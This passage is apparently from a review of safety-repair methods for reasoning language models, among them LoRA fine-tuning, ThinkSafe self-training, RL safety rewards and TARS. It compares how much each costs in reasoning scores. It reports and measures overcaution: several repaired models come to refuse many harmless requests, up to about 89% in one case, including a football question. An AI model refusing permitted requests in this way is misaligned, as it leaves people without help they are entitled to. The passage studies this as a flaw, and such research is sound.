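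Without the harmless examples, over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model reached 54.7%. The over-refusal figures in the table are probably too low, though, because the 100 training examples came from XSTest, the same collection as the test questions.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affected the results, and 0.000005 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. A lower rate preserved reasoning slightly better but left the model much less safe, and higher rates damaged both. Huang and colleagues used ten times the best rate, so their training settings may account for some of the safety tax.

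### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how the model learns from it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

W(new) = W + c · B · A, where c is a fixed scaling factor.

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers independently. At rank 4, *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, so LoRA trains only 40,000 numbers. Earlier research suggested that refusal depends on only a few directions inside a model, so a small change might be enough to teach refusal, and would leave the weights used for reasoning mostly unchanged.

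The method worked well on DeepSeek's distilled 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The best versions of the smaller model matched or slightly beat the original on a maths test and two programming tests, but did slightly worse on GPQA. They scored about three points lower on safety than the fully fine-tuned model. The larger model was as safe as with full fine-tuning, but had a small but persistent loss in reasoning.

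This was the same kind of data that had done so much damage in Huang and colleagues' study, so refusal examples don't have to ruin reasoning. Why LoRA helps is less clear. Its changes overlapped less with the original weights than those of full fine-tuning, but the difference was sometimes small. Reducing the overlap further raised scores slightly on some tests and lowered them slightly on others.

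Their comparison also covers only harmful requests and reasoning tests. Lee and colleagues applied LoRA with DirectRefusal to seven models, and all of them refused more harmless requests, so LoRA doesn't stop a model from learning to refuse too much, even if it protects maths scores. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 1.2% of harmless requests to refusing 43.6%.

### Training on the model's own refusals

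Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, trains the model being repaired on its own responses. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful request, saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. The model writes a trace and an answer, and a safety classifier removes unsafe responses. The researchers then train the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. For harmless requests, the model answers as usual.

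The argument for this uses KL divergence. If *p* is the probability that the model already responds safely to a request, then for any set of safe training responses,

KL(training responses ‖ model) = −log p + KL(training responses ‖ the model's own safe responses).

The first term is the unavoidable divergence from ruling out unsafe responses, about 1.6 when *p* = 0.2. The second term is zero only if the training responses have the same distribution as the model's own safe responses, so a teacher that writes differently adds to the total. The refusal instruction also changes how the model writes, so ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum on harmful requests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

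Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on safety data written by a DeepSeek distilled model of similar size, but by only half a point after training on its own responses.

ThinkSafe worked best on models that were already fairly safe. Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, its reasoning average rose from 76.1% to 78.4%, and it refused only 1.2% of harmless requests. The smallest distilled DeepSeek model still gave unsafe answers to 74.1% of StrongREJECT requests afterwards. The method depends on the model being able to produce sensible refusals when told to. Lee and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training data and to judge the final answers, which may favour their method.

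### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses, but the model keeps generating new ones as it changes during training. Like Latif and colleagues' ESPG, it needs a judge to evaluate the responses rather than example refusals for the model to copy.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same STAR-1 requests. The reward came from an existing model of human preferences. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests, and higher scores are better throughout the table.

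| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, no repair | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 | 46.30 |
| With STAR-1 SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 | 46.88 |
| With RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 | 49.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, no repair | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 | 74.22 |
| With STAR-1 SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 | 74.69 |
| With RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 | 75.16 |

RL produced the safest version of both models. Its advantage in reasoning is less certain. The distilled model's GPQA score fell after SFT and recovered with RL, but the two methods ranked the other way around in Qwen3-8B. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the distilled model's average score across the study's four reasoning tests, and RL raised it by 1.4 points.

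Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT makes the model explore fewer lines of reasoning. They measured how uncertain the models were about what to write at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On AIME problems, this uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT, but only to 3.00 after RL. The SFT model still scored slightly higher than the original on AIME 2024, so the narrower exploration doesn't seem to have lowered its score there.

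AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, and the comparison has no matching test of harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models refuse those too. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found that when they rewarded a model only for safe responses to harmful requests, its reasoning became shorter and it started refusing harmless questions, including "How do I shoot a goal in football?"

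Their solution, called TARS, uses a different reward for each kind of request:

- for a harmful request, the reward is a safety score for the answer;
- for a harmless request, including one that only sounds alarming, it is a helpfulness score;
- if the response lacks a properly marked reasoning trace, the reward is zero.

Training on harmless requests encourages the model to keep reasoning, because refusing every request gets little reward on the harmless ones. Reasoning traces became longer as the share of harmless requests rose.

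TARS gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions than SFT, preference training or RL without reasoning, all on the same requests. But it starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model and teaches reasoning and safety together, rather than restoring safety after reasoning training. The comparison therefore can't show how much reasoning ability a model would lose in such a repair.

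RL also takes longer. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues' GRPO run took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three, including the time to generate its training data. The ThinkSafe model was safer, but the GRPO model scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning.

### The repairs side by side

Four of the studies give figures for the same model, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The table shows percentages before and after each repair.

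| Repair | Tested by | Unsafe | Reasoning average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | Wang and colleagues | 54.6 → 6.7 | 60.4 → 57.4 | about 31 after, in two models |
| RealSafe-R1 | Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | 54.5 → 1.5 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| DirectRefusal, with LoRA | Lee and colleagues | 57.9 → 45.4 | 69.2 → 67.6 | 1.2 → 43.6 |
| SafeChain, with LoRA | Lee and colleagues | 57.9 → 50.5 | 69.2 → 69.3 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
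| STAR-1, with LoRA | Lee and colleagues | 57.9 → 49.9 | 69.2 → 68.2 | 1.2 → 2.4 |
| ThinkSafe, with LoRA | Lee and colleagues | 57.9 → 39.2 | 69.2 → 69.6 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| STAR-1 | Jia and colleagues | 74 → 41 | 54.5 → 54.5 | no figure |
| RL | Jia and colleagues | 74 → 34 | 54.5 → 55.9 | no figure |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The RealSafe-R1 row shows full compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts, and its reasoning average leaves out TruthfulQA. In Jia and colleagues' rows, the unsafe column counts every AIR-Bench request the model didn't refuse. The other rows average several sets of harmful requests, and the reasoning tests also differ.

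Training on the same STAR-1 data gave very different results in two studies. On StrongREJECT, Wang and colleagues' repaired model gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of requests and Lee and colleagues' to 47.9%, although both studies used versions of Llama Guard as the judge. Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA on a small part of the model. Lee and colleagues' model also lost less reasoning performance (1.0 point, compared with 3.0 for Wang and colleagues' model, on partly different tests). Some methods may therefore appear to preserve reasoning better because they change the model's behaviour less.

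### Is the tax inherent?

The large losses in Huang and colleagues' study look avoidable. Training with LoRA on the same kind of refusals avoided most of them, and brief reasoning about the request made the losses from full fine-tuning much smaller. Zhang, Loye and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model went from 63.3% unsafe to 6.7% with its reasoning scores intact. These results suggest that safety and reasoning are not inherently in conflict.

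Some models may still lose a point or two, but the tests are too noisy to tell. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points in a single run.

The trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal is harder to avoid. In Zhang, Loye and colleagues' study, all four kinds of data that brought the average unsafe rate below 12% also raised over-refusal. Harmless examples reduce over-refusal, but in STAR-1 they also made the model slightly less safe. Some requests are ambiguous, so a model that becomes more cautious about them will refuse some people who have good reasons for asking.

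None of these studies compares repairing a model after reasoning training with mixing the same safety examples into the reasoning data from the start, using the same total amount of training. The nearest evidence comes from separate experiments on the s1.1 models. Yong and Bach mixed 50 safety examples into the training data for the 7-billion-parameter version, which prevented most of the safety loss without hurting maths or science. Huang and colleagues repaired the 32-billion-parameter version with 1,000 examples and lost at least seven points. That favours early mixing, but the experiments also differ in model size, safety data and judge.

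A fair comparison of when to add safety examples would train two copies of the same instruct model on the same reasoning and safety examples for the same number of steps, varying only when the safety examples appear. It would also need to test both copies on harmless requests that sound alarming, because training that restores safety can make a model refuse most of these requests without changing its maths scores.
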